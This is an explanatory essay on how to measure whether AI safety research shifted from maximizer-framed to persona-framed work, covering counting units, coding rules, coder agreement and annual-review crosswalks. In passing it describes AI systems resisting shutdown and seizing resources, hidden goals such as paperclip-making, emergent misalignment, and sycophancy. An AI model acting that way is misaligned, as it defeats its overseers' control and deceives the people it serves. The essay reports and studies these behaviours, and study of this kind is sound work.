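# Measuring shifts in AI safety research: the data sources and their biases

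## What it means to say that safety research has shifted

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious unintended harm and how to prevent it. The field combines mathematics, experiments on language models and a good deal of argument, and people who follow it often describe its history as a move from one kind of work to another. In one current account, the field moved away from maximizer-framed work and toward persona-framed work between 2022 and 2026. Maximizer-framed work treats an advanced AI as an agent that chooses actions to maximize a utility function. Persona-framed work treats a model's behavior as coming from a character that the model has learned to enact.

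The claim that safety research has shifted may be true, but it combines a statement about quantities with one about content, and it usually implies something about motives too. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

### The two framings

The maximizer framing comes from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its utility. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will come to resemble such agents unless their designers take steps to prevent it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version from 2008, is easier to follow. A traveler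 who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel between them without ending up better off. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so a system that can rewrite its own code has reason to remove them, until it behaves like a consistent maximizer. Even if its goal is as innocent as playing chess, it will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play when it is off, and it will try to get more resources, because they allow it to play more. The argument doesn't assume malice or a particular design, and Omohundro meant it to cover both neural nets and theorem provers. Researchers could therefore use it to reason about systems that did not yet exist.

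The persona framing starts instead from the way developers make language models. In the first phase, called pre-training, they train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) argues that this process produces a simulator rather than an agent in the old sense, and calls the characters in the simulator's text simulacra. janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the company Conjecture, compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both an animal hunting for food and a rock rolling downhill without sharing the animal's aims. On this view, the characters may plan and scheme, and two in the same text may have opposite aims, but they disappear when the scene changes.

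*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to commercial assistants. It proposed that post-training, the later phase in which developers reinforce some responses and discourage others, refines one particular character, the Assistant. Training on a response should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way. Other researchers had trained a model to write insecure code and found, to their surprise, that it went on to express a desire to harm people. When they changed the prompts to ask for insecure code outright, so that the model was only following instructions, the wider change did not appear.

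The same observation can look different under the two framings. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's written reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example of a maximizer with a trivial aim. Someone who thinks in terms of maximizers sees a hidden goal of the kind the older theory warns about. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged such a goal, and think the model drew it from depictions of AI in its training text. That explanation seems right for paperclips, but it does not rule out the older framing, and they do not claim that it does. They leave open whether the network has some agency of its own behind the Assistant, in which case the questions about maximizers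 still apply.

### Three questions in one claim

Anyone who claims that research moved from one framing to the other should be able to say whether the shares of effort changed, whether the work itself changed or only its name, and what caused the change.

Counting can show only whether shares have changed. The counts come from five sources: annual reviews of research agendas, grant databases, tallies of papers and citations, company publications, and job postings.

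Tracking research by its terms or headings can give a false picture of what has changed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's public writing, follows the word "policy" from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule by which a program picks its next action, to governance, as in "usage policy". A search for the word would make two unrelated interests look like one continuous interest. The Shallow Review is a yearly catalogue of technical safety work, and its *Methodology* lists "character training" and "model specs" (written statements of how a model should behave) among the sections new in 2025. These headings may reflect new work, or the editors may have found a better name for old work. Shallow Review's *Character training and persona steering* leaves some doubt about which, because one of its thirteen entries is a method for reducing deception, which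 would fit equally well under honesty.

The theory also shows continuity, since janus kept much of the older vocabulary. The "prediction orthogonality thesis" builds on the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. In janus's version, a model that only predicts can simulate agents with any goal. This idea could fit under either framing, but a rule for assigning papers to categories has to place it somewhere.

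Research may have shifted because researchers changed their views about what AI is like, or because their employers were selling chatbots. Either cause would have the same effect on the counts.

### Portfolios and units of count

A research portfolio is the way a field, a funder or a company divides its research effort among kinds of work at a given time. A portfolio shift is a change in those shares over time. The term comes from business. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research portfolios in science policy*, observed that public funders were using it more and more, although it remained ill-defined outside corporate research, where firms look for economic returns. Earlier analysts of the scientific literature had concentrated on spotting emerging topics, but the approach in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) covers all the choices in a portfolio, including unfashionable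 ones. A long list of exciting persona papers is therefore not enough to show a shift. The business metaphor can mislead, because managers decide a company's portfolio, while a field's portfolio is the sum of what many people chose separately and can shift without anyone having decided that it should.

"Effort" can be counted in papers, grants, dollars, people or computing power, and the choice of unit greatly affects the result. Among the thirteen entries in the Shallow Review's persona section, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has eleven authors and the essay "the void" has one. The two count equally in a tally of items, but the first counts eleven times as much in a tally of people. Counting by computing power would widen such differences. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agency and goals are, is probably the nearest thing to a purely maximizer-framed specialty.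 In the essay *Agent foundations*, a researcher in that specialty describes spending the time reading math books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, with no use for experiments. Such work would add almost nothing to a count by computing power.

The figures in the table below are invented but plausible. Suppose that in 2022 persona-framed work consists mostly of essays by individuals living on grants, and that by 2026 company teams do most of it, running large experiments funded by their companies.

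| Unit of count | Persona-framed work, 2022 | Persona-framed work, 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 of 100 | 12 of 300 | 5% to 4% |
| Grant dollars | $2 million of $40 million | $2 million of $100 million | 5% to 2% |
| People (full-time equivalents) | 6 of 200 | 48 of 600 | 3% to 8% |
| Computing power (processor-hours) | 1,000 of 100,000 | 240,000 of 2,000,000 | 1% to 12% |

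The field is moving gradually away from persona-framed work when measured by papers or grants, but rapidly toward it when measured by people or computing power. All four rows are correct. Researchers' time is probably closest to what most people mean by effort, but outsiders can seldom observe it directly.

### Level and share

The level of a kind of work is the amount of it, and its share is that amount divided by the total. The level can rise while the share falls, as in the invented row for papers, where the level goes from 5 to 12 but the share drops from 5% to 4% because the field as a whole has tripled. In general, the new share equals the old share multiplied by the category's growth factor and divided by the field's, which here gives 5% × 2.4 ÷ 3 = 4%.

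In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations almost disappeared over those years, and its share of safety papers did fall from 17.6% to 0.6%. But those percentages correspond to about 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, so the specialty grew slightly while the field grew 38-fold.

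The 2020 baseline is six papers, and Silva and Oduro warn that its shares are unstable. Even across all years the collection has only 34 papers, so each one accounts for about three percentage points of the total. It leaves out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, and so contains neither *Simulators* nor *The Persona Selection Model*. Because the classification scheme also has no category for persona-framed work, the study bears on at most half of the claim.

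That half still casts doubt on the starting point. Interpretability and related work, which tries to explain what goes on inside models, already made up 56% of the safety papers in 2020. Its share then also fell, to 33%, even as the number of papers rose from about 19 to more than 400. So agent foundations was not the main thing that safety research at these conferences was moving away from. janus remarked in 2022 that thinking about agents had largely driven alignment theory. That may be true of theory, and of the forums where theorists posted, but not of the field as a whole.

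A topic's share can also fall without anyone leaving it, although "moved" suggests that people dropped one subject for another. The same percentages would result if every agent-foundations researcher of 2020 had carried on as before and many newcomers had taken up something else. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to follow named people from year to year, which is impossible with yearly totals alone.

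### Who acts on the answer

Funders, among others, need to know whether the amount of work on a topic has fallen or only its share of the field. A funder who hears that maximizer-framed work has collapsed may rush to fund it. If only the share fell, the money goes to a specialty that was holding steady and may not have the people to spend it well. The opposite mistake is probably worse. If the amount of work did fall and the funder dismisses the decline as a change in fashion, the last people who know the subject may leave, and their expertise is slow to rebuild.

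A student choosing a doctoral subject risks years of work. If they take a rise in persona-framed papers as a sign of jobs, they may find that the rise consisted of unfunded essays. They may also avoid maximizer theory because it seems abandoned, and so miss a small subject with unsolved problems and little competition.

Critics of the field also rely on portfolio claims. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a "distraction argument" that a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that AI already does, especially to marginalized people. Silva and Oduro, who argue that safety research ignores harm to Black communities, report that in 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, the field concerned with discrimination, privacy and similar issues, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. But ethics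 had also grown, from 318 papers in 2020, and its share of all accepted papers had stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Counting only the machine learning and language conferences, its share fell to 4.2%.

A critic can therefore say truthfully that safety research has grown more than ethics research, but these totals give little support to the claim that safety took papers away from ethics. Money and attention may have shifted differently, but conference papers measure neither. If critics claim more than the counts support, opponents can easily rebut them, and the complaint about neglected harms gets lost, even though it doesn't depend on whether safety diverted anything from ethics.

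## Setting the categories before counting

Every count in the previous section depended on someone deciding which papers were safety papers and how to categorize them. An analyst who makes these decisions while watching the totals can produce almost any trend, usually without intending to. It is safer to make them before counting, in a fixed order. The analyst first writes the inclusion rule for "safety", then defines the categories and chooses whether a paper can have more than one label. Next, two coders separately label the same sample, and the analyst measures how well they agree. The rules then stay the same for every year.

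### The inclusion rule

An inclusion rule determines which items enter the dataset. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the conference papers that matched at least one, then used a language model to filter out the irrelevant ones. Silva and Oduro avoided keywords because "alignment" can refer to lining up images as well as to aligning AI with human values. They instead gave a language model a written definition: research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

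The two rules give very different results. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Under Silva and Oduro's rule, only 27.3% of these counted as safety, while 31.0% counted as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller follow an older, broader agenda in which robustness is a safety problem, whereas Silva and Oduro chose the definition that AI companies use in their safety frameworks. Both choices are reasonable, but shares from the two datasets are not comparable.

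The rules for borderline papers matter just as much. Silva and Oduro count interpretability work as safety research if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies toy models. This probably helps explain why interpretability made up so much of their 2020 baseline. If they had required papers to state a concern about advanced AI, the baseline might have been smaller, with a larger share of agent foundations.

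Another of their rules could produce a trend by itself. Work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes) counts as reliability for narrow vision models but as safety for language models. Researchers who switched from image classifiers to chatbots would therefore be counted as moving into safety, even if they kept working on the same problem.

### Categories and labels

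In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) coded 4,790 software engineering papers from 2018 to 2026 to settle an argument about whether language models had changed the field. They built 22 problem categories from conference session names, authors' keywords and recurring descriptions, merging synonyms. They assigned each paper by the problem it studied, whatever technique it used, and separately recorded how it engaged with AI. This let them find that 92.6% of the AI papers from 2023 onward addressed problems that the field already had in 2018–2022. If they had mixed problems and techniques in one list, they would have seen only a surge in papers about language models.

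When each paper has a single label, the shares add up to 100%, and one category's share can rise only if another's falls. This makes single labels suitable for claims about a shift. Multiple labels describe papers more accurately, but the shares can then add up to more than 100% and all rise together. A sensible compromise is to give each paper one primary label for calculating shares and an optional secondary label for checking them. Silva and Oduro did this for topics but allowed several labels for methods.

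If each paper gets only one label, the analyst needs a rule for papers that fit two categories equally well. Saghi and colleagues expected few papers to question the direction of AI research, so they assigned borderline papers to that category. Only 4.3% of AI papers ended up there, and the tie rule can't explain the low figure because it could only have raised it. For a trend, it is harder to know in advance which rule is cautious, so the analyst should calculate the shares both ways.

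### Five hard cases

Difficult examples are a good test of draft definitions. Suppose coders can classify a work by its vocabulary, its method or the threat it addresses. Under the vocabulary rule, a work is persona-framed if its title or summary contains "persona", "character" or "personality", and maximizer-framed if it contains "utility function" or "goal-directed". Under the method rule, coders classify the work by what the researchers did, and under the threat rule, by the harm the researchers want to prevent.

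Betley and colleagues (2025) reported the insecure-code result from the previous section and called it emergent misalignment. The finding can be stated without mentioning personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) then traced the effect to features inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters, especially a "toxic persona". The vocabulary rule would count the follow-up as persona-framed and leave out the original, although both concern the same effect.

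Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers take the model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and subtract the average when it doesn't. The result is a direction that they can monitor, or use to strengthen or suppress the trait. The work uses the vocabulary of personas, but its method is interpretability. One threat it addresses is that fine-tuning can cause unwanted changes in a model's behavior, which is also the concern raised by emergent misalignment.

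Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring it and reported difficulty separating it from related concepts in alignment. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far a model's agreement moves when a prompt's wording leans toward or against a claim. It tested six models and nearly eliminated the effect by having them consider what they would answer under the opposite assumption. Flattery is a character trait in everyday speech, but the *SWAY* abstract contains none of the persona words, and it mentions no danger larger than wrong or inconsistent answers. One coder might therefore choose reliability, while another, thinking of systems that tell their overseers what they want to hear, might choose safety. The threat rule will work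 only if coders go by what the abstract states.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) may not be research, since it consists mostly of instructions to the model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists risky situations, honesty, personality and style among the Spec's subjects. A count of research papers should exclude the Spec but could include Guo and Wolfe's tests of how well models follow it.

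Finally, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a score for how well an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. The work is motivated by concern about harm from AI. Its vocabulary makes it maximizer-framed, but it treats being a maximizer as a matter of degree. It probably still belongs in the category, because the measure depends on utility functions.

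| Work | By vocabulary | By method | By threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Neither framing | Fine-tuning experiment | Unwanted effects of training |
| Persona vectors | Persona-framed | Interpretability | Unwanted effects of training |
| Sycophancy measure | Neither framing | Benchmark and mitigation | Unreliable answers |
| Model specification | Persona-framed | Policy document | Several |
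| Goal-directedness measure | Maximizer-framed | Formal theory | Pursuit of harmful goals |

The method rule can't separate the two framings, but it could show a move from theory to experiment, which is often what people have in mind. None of the rules quite fits the definition of persona-framed work, which concerns how researchers explain behavior. The best solution is to record vocabulary, method, threat and explanation in separate fields, so that anyone can recalculate the trend using a different rule.

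Separate fields also protect against circular findings. Silva and Oduro's definitions classed most research on racial bias as ethics, so reporting that such research was rarely classed as safety would have proved little. Silva and Oduro also recorded, independently of the class, whether each abstract described the racial harm in the language of safety or of ethics. Similarly, if an analyst defines persona-framed work by words that became popular in 2025, the count of such work is bound to grow.

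### Work that is both safety and product development

A company can use persona vectors to prevent dangerous behavior or to make a chatbot more pleasant, and a model specification serves both purposes. No definition will settle such cases to everyone's satisfaction, so the analyst should mark them as mixed and report every total with and without them. When they are left out, they should be removed from the field's total as well as from the category.

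In an invented example, persona-framed work grows from 5% of safety papers in 2022 (5 of 100) to 12% in 2026 (36 of 300). The 2022 papers include 10 that are also product work, 1 of them persona-framed. The 2026 papers include 100 that are also product work, 26 of them persona-framed. Without the product work, the persona share grows only from 4.4% (4 of 90) to 5% (10 of 200). Almost the whole shift comes from papers that are also product work, which a single total would not show.

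Silva and Oduro also reported two totals. Their first pass kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and their second kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least an equal goal. The narrower series ran about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the broader one but had the same shape, so the growth in safety papers did not depend on which criterion they used.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two coders working separately can't agree, the categories exist mainly in the head of whoever wrote them. The simplest measure is the percentage of papers to which they give the same label, but two people who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

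kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 100 papers is persona-framed.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 papers. Each says "yes" 15% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of papers. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. On the usual scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

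Two human coders in Saghi and colleagues' study labelled the same 88 AI papers. They agreed on 65.9% when choosing among the 22 problems and on 86.4% when choosing among three ways of engaging with AI. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680, because people choosing among 22 categories seldom agree by chance. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the others. When two language models were compared on Silva and Oduro's test for side notes, agreement was 85% but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed. Many kinds of safety research are rare, so it is best to report both raw agreement and kappa.

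Neither figure shows whether the coders would report the same share. If coder B alone had labeled all ten disputed papers in the table persona-framed, agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be 0.62, but coder A would report a share of 10% and coder B a share of 20%. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of bias against homeless people, warns of the same problem when language models do the coding. Anyone who wants to measure a shift should compare the coders' totals as well as their labels.

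Low agreement often means that the instructions are unclear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote the instructions for one political science task, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa. After a revision, the coders should label a fresh sample, since they have already discussed or puzzled over the old one. The sample should include papers from every year to test whether definitions written in 2026 also work for the language of 2020.

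Once the categories are set, the coding rules stay fixed. If the coders later add a category for a new kind of work, they have to apply it to the earlier years too, which annual reviews with changing headings generally don't do.

### Correcting for misclassification

Frozen rules still leave mistakes, which may not cancel out. Sensitivity is the fraction of a category's true members that coders find. Specificity is the fraction of non-members that they correctly leave out. The analyst estimates both from a validation sample that careful readers have labelled. The observed share then has two parts, the members found and the non-members let in by mistake:

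observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the true share in 1978, for use in medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the derivation. The result is:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If coders have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed share of 12% is corrected to (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%. An observed share of 20% needs no correction, because the errors cancel. If 200 of 1,000 papers truly belong, the coders miss 40 of them and wrongly include 40 of the other 800. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for this balancing point, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The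 raw share is too high below this point and too low above it.

By the same algebra, if the error rates stay constant, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75. A rise from 12% to 20% in the raw figures corresponds to a true rise from 9.3% to 20%. Constant errors make a shift look smaller, but they can't create or reverse one as long as the coding is better than chance.

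Small categories are the hardest to correct. With a specificity of 0.95, coders would assign about 5% of papers to a category even if none belonged there, and if they assign fewer, the corrected share is negative. The correction also adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV, which lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the validation data included only 32 women without HIV, so the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. An analyst of rare agendas therefore needs many validated papers from outside the category as well as inside it.

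The error rates may also differ between groups. If they do, Edwards and colleagues advise estimating them separately for each group, which in a study of trends means for each year.

### Language models as coders

People can label a few hundred papers carefully, but rarely tens of thousands, so recent studies use language models. Two people also coded 88 of the papers labelled by the model that Saghi and colleagues used. For the problem studied, agreement (kappa) between the model and the human coders ranged from 0.640 to 0.801, compared with 0.624 between the two humans. For the way a paper engaged with AI, the model's agreement with the humans ranged from 0.588 to 0.679, compared with 0.680 between them. The second task is closer to judging a paper's framing, and the model did slightly worse on it, though 88 papers are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference.

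Other comparisons gave similar results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) tested how well a model identified the research methods mentioned in abstracts. It found that 90.5% of the model's identifications were correct and that the model caught 99.1% of those the human coders had agreed on. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model with two experts in checking 96 papers for shared data and code. The model agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

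Nakamura and colleagues ran the broadest test, in which 13 models and three doctoral students coded texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, average human agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the humans. On the other seven, human agreement was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the same texts as the people did. There is therefore little reason to prefer human coders for routine cases, and disagreement among models is an easy way to find the papers that people should read.

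Agreement can still hide systematic errors. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that models consistently overused some labels and underused others. Checking with a second model may not reveal these errors, since models often make the same mistakes.

A change of model between years is more dangerous, because the error rates change with it. Suppose that the true share of persona-framed work stays at 4%. An analyst codes the first year with a model whose sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity 0.95, and gets 8%. The next year the analyst switches to a better model, with values of 0.95 and 0.99, and gets 4.8%. Persona-framed work seems to have fallen by two-fifths, and the only thing that changed was the quality of the coding. (These figures are invented.)

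Analysts who use a language model to classify papers may not know when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four commercial models for bias in investment decisions and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, one had been withdrawn, and the fourth gave significantly different results under the same name. Those findings may not apply to classifying papers, and *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) found more stability on labelling tasks. GPT-4's average accuracy across 14 tasks changed by only 0.007 between April and November 2023. But even at the same accuracy, a model could wrongly include more papers in a category and wrongly leave out fewer, which would raise that category's measured share.

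The choice of model and prompt also makes it easier for analysts to find what they hope for. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined comparisons with no true difference. In 94.4% of them, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Analysts should therefore choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they planned to try.

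The simplest protection is to code all the years in one run with one model, preferably one the analyst can download and keep. When a later update requires a new model, both models should code the same earlier year, and the difference between their totals shows how much of any change comes from the switch. A fixed model may still do worse on some years than others. For example, it could miss persona-framed papers from 2022 because those papers used the term "simulacra". A validation sample drawn from the whole period would average out such differences. The study of German debates tested its correction on equal numbers of human-labelled texts from each of 14 decades, and a study of safety research should draw equal numbers from each year.

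## Using annual reviews of alignment research

Annual reviews may be the easiest source on how safety researchers divide their effort, because the compilers have already found and sorted the work. However, the compilers chose categories to help that year's readers find things, and changed them when they thought of better ones, so someone has to match the categories across years before using them to measure a trend.

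### How the compilers worked

Two series cover most of the past decade. The pseudonymous writer Larks published the first to advise donors, with an edition for each year from 2016 to 2021. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks (2019) likened the job to GiveWell's evaluation of global health charities and to a securities analyst's work. Larks read what each organization had produced and compared it with the organization's budget. In an early edition, Larks admitted failing to reduce the choice of charities to a science and instead weighed output against resources subjectively.

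The coverage was wide for one person's work. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* credits Larks with evaluating a large fraction of that year's research. But Larks grouped the research by organization, so anyone who wants shares by topic has to go back to the papers. A reviewer writing for donors also has less reason to look closely at company teams that don't need donations. Labels can also change when the subject doesn't. The series kept the same purpose but went from "AI Risk" in *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to "AI Safety" in *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* and "AI Alignment" in *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2018).

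Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, and Stag started the second series in late 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. It lists research agendas, and they did not write it mainly for donors. They argued that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing the current allocation, and that the field had no shared record of what people had abandoned or renamed. Stephen McAleese, jordine and David Mathers joined them for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). Arb Research produced the 2025 edition with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

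| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas or groups listed | About 55 | About 65 | About 70 |
| Links to work | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Time per entry | Not given | About one hour | About two hours |
| Search | Mostly the compilers' own knowledge | The 2023 list, papers from arXiv and conferences, the top 100 Alignment Forum posts | arXiv papers matching three search terms, all papers by about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts |
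| Inclusion rule | Leech had heard of it and someone was recently working on it | "Vibes", meaning that it seemed relevant | Manual choice after a language model had filtered the candidates |
| Staff estimates | Mostly single guesses | Mostly ranges | Ranges |
| Funding | Budgets and guesses | Publicly announced funding, 2023–4 | No figures |

(The first two numbers of agendas come from counting the entries in the main lists.)

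The list of agendas grew slowly while the number of links quadrupled. Arb Research says its team looked harder and the field had grown, by an estimated 20% or so a year. At that rate, the 300 links in 2024 would have become 360 in 2025. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 2.2, presumably comes from the search. A topic that kept its share of the field should therefore have about 2.7 times as many links in 2025 as in 2024.

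The funding figures are even harder to compare. For reward learning, which studies how AI systems can infer what people want, the 2023 edition lists resources of $12.2 million, which was the 2021 figure for the entire Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. For much the same agenda, the 2024 edition lists publicly announced funding of more than $1,500. This apparent drop comes entirely from a change in what the compilers recorded. Adding up the figures within one year is also unreliable because the 2023 edition lists Redwood Research's full $5.3 million budget under each of two agendas.

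### Three topics in three editions

Searching only for "agent foundations" would miss similar work filed under another heading and suggest that the research had stopped and then restarted. The main list for 2023 has no "agent foundations" heading. In 2024 "MIRI Agent Foundations" appears in the "Graveyard", where the compilers put inactive agendas, and in 2025 "Agent foundations" is an active heading with ten outputs. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had turned to governance, but some of its theorists continued their work elsewhere. The compilers had been filing similar work under "Understanding agency", which had eight entries in 2023 and six in 2024 and was gone by 2025.

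The staff estimates are too imprecise to show whether this area was shrinking. The 2023 entries under "Understanding agency" total 18 to 22 full-time equivalents, excluding one entry with no estimate. The 2024 total is between 6.5 and 42.5, because four of the six entries are listed only as "1-10", so staffing could have fallen by about two-thirds or doubled.

The "Interpretability" heading covered six agendas in 2023 and seven in 2024. In 2025 it became "White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)", with 14 agendas and 202 of 826 outputs, counting an output once for each heading it appears under. Part of this growth came from reorganization. In 2024 the compilers put lie detection and activation engineering (changing a model's internal activity to steer its output) under "Control the thing", and the study of how models learn in a separate group. In 2025 they put all three under white-box safety.

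Persona-framed work is the hardest to follow, because the reviews had no heading for personas or character before 2025. The 2023 and 2024 editions list janus, who wrote *Simulators*, under "Cyborgism", the use of language models to make human alignment researchers more productive. Elsewhere, personas came up mainly as something to ignore, as when the compilers listed "assume no simulated agents" among the assumptions they attributed to ordinary post-training work. In 2025 Arb Research introduced a group called "Model psychology", with 64 outputs under five headings, including "Character training and persona steering".

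### Building a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one edition onto those of another. When a category has only been renamed, the crosswalk needs just one row to match the old name to the new one. In 2024, for example, the compilers changed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" because they thought people should be able to accept the name of their own category.

Activation engineering is harder to track because the compilers treated it differently each year. In 2023 they listed it twice, once as interpretability with about 15 people and once under "Surgical model edits" with about 20, and gave the same outputs for both. In 2024 it had one entry with 12 outputs, or 4% of that year's links, and in 2025 it had 15 outputs, or 1.9%. Anyone comparing the two percentages would conclude that activation engineering's share of the field had fallen by about half.

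The first step in checking this is to compare the categories' contents rather than their names. The 2024 entry included simple probes that detect when a model is about to misbehave, and a study that traced a model's refusals to a single direction in its internal activity. By 2025, work of this kind had its own heading, "Monitoring concepts", and steering a model while it runs had another. The next step is to group categories until the group covers roughly the same research in both years, and only then to calculate shares.

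| 2025 heading | Outputs | Share of about 800 links |
|---|---|---|
| Activation engineering | 15 | 1.9% |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 1.4% |
| Inference-time: Steering | 4 | 0.5% |
| All three | 30 | 3.8% |
| Activation engineering in 2024, for comparison | 12 | 4.0% of about 300 |

Almost all of the decline disappears. The match is imperfect because an output that appears under two headings counts twice, and some of the monitoring work might have gone under "Concept-based interp" in 2024. An analyst could check how much this matters by filing the 12 outputs from 2024 under the 2025 headings and the 30 from 2025 under the 2024 headings. If many fall outside the group, the group contains the wrong headings.

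Shares matter even when a category changes little besides its name. "Sparse Autoencoders", a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into separate concepts, became "Sparse Coding" in 2025 with almost the same definition. Its count rose from 17 outputs to 44, but its share of all outputs fell slightly, from 5.7% to 5.5%.

### New headings and new work

The five headings under "Model psychology" came from different places, and only one of them is clearly new.

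| 2025 heading | Outputs | Nearest category in 2024 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | None | New |
| Model values / model preferences | 14 | No clear match | Uncertain |
| Character training and persona steering | 13 | Several | Mixed |
| Model specs and constitutions | 11 | Iterative alignment | Split off |
| Model psychopathology | 9 | Eliciting model anomalies | Renamed |

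"Model psychopathology" covers oddities such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to work out that B is A. The 2023 edition already listed the reversal curse as an example under "Eliciting model anomalies". Both earlier editions included training models on written principles among the techniques of iterative alignment. Even the umbrella term was in use in 2023, when the entry on capability evaluations included a pointer to "Model Psychology".

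The persona heading itself covers a mixture of work. The method for reducing deception that Shallow Review lists there, self-other overlap, was under "Miscellaneous" in 2024, in the entry for the company AE Studio. Persona vectors could have gone under activation engineering, where two of the researchers behind them are also listed.

New headings also depend on how hard the compilers search. If a topic's share of all outputs stayed constant, 13 outputs in 2025 would correspond to about five in 2024. Compilers can easily spread five essays and papers across other headings, but 13 need a heading of their own. A topic can therefore gain a heading even if it has grown no faster than the field.

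"Model psychology" also includes work that isn't persona-framed. The work on model values describes what models prefer in terms of utility functions, so its vocabulary belongs to the other framing. Excluding it leaves between 13 and 50 persona-framed outputs in 2025, or 1.6% to 6% of the 826. Nobody has sorted the 2024 links by the same rule, so there is no comparable range for that year.

### Who gets listed

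The 2023 rule depended on what Leech had heard of, and therefore on whom Leech knew. Leech disclosed often working with the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which had two entries that year, each with an estimated staff of four. Both may well have deserved inclusion, but an equally small group that Leech had never met could easily have been missing, and its first appearance in a later edition would have looked like new research.

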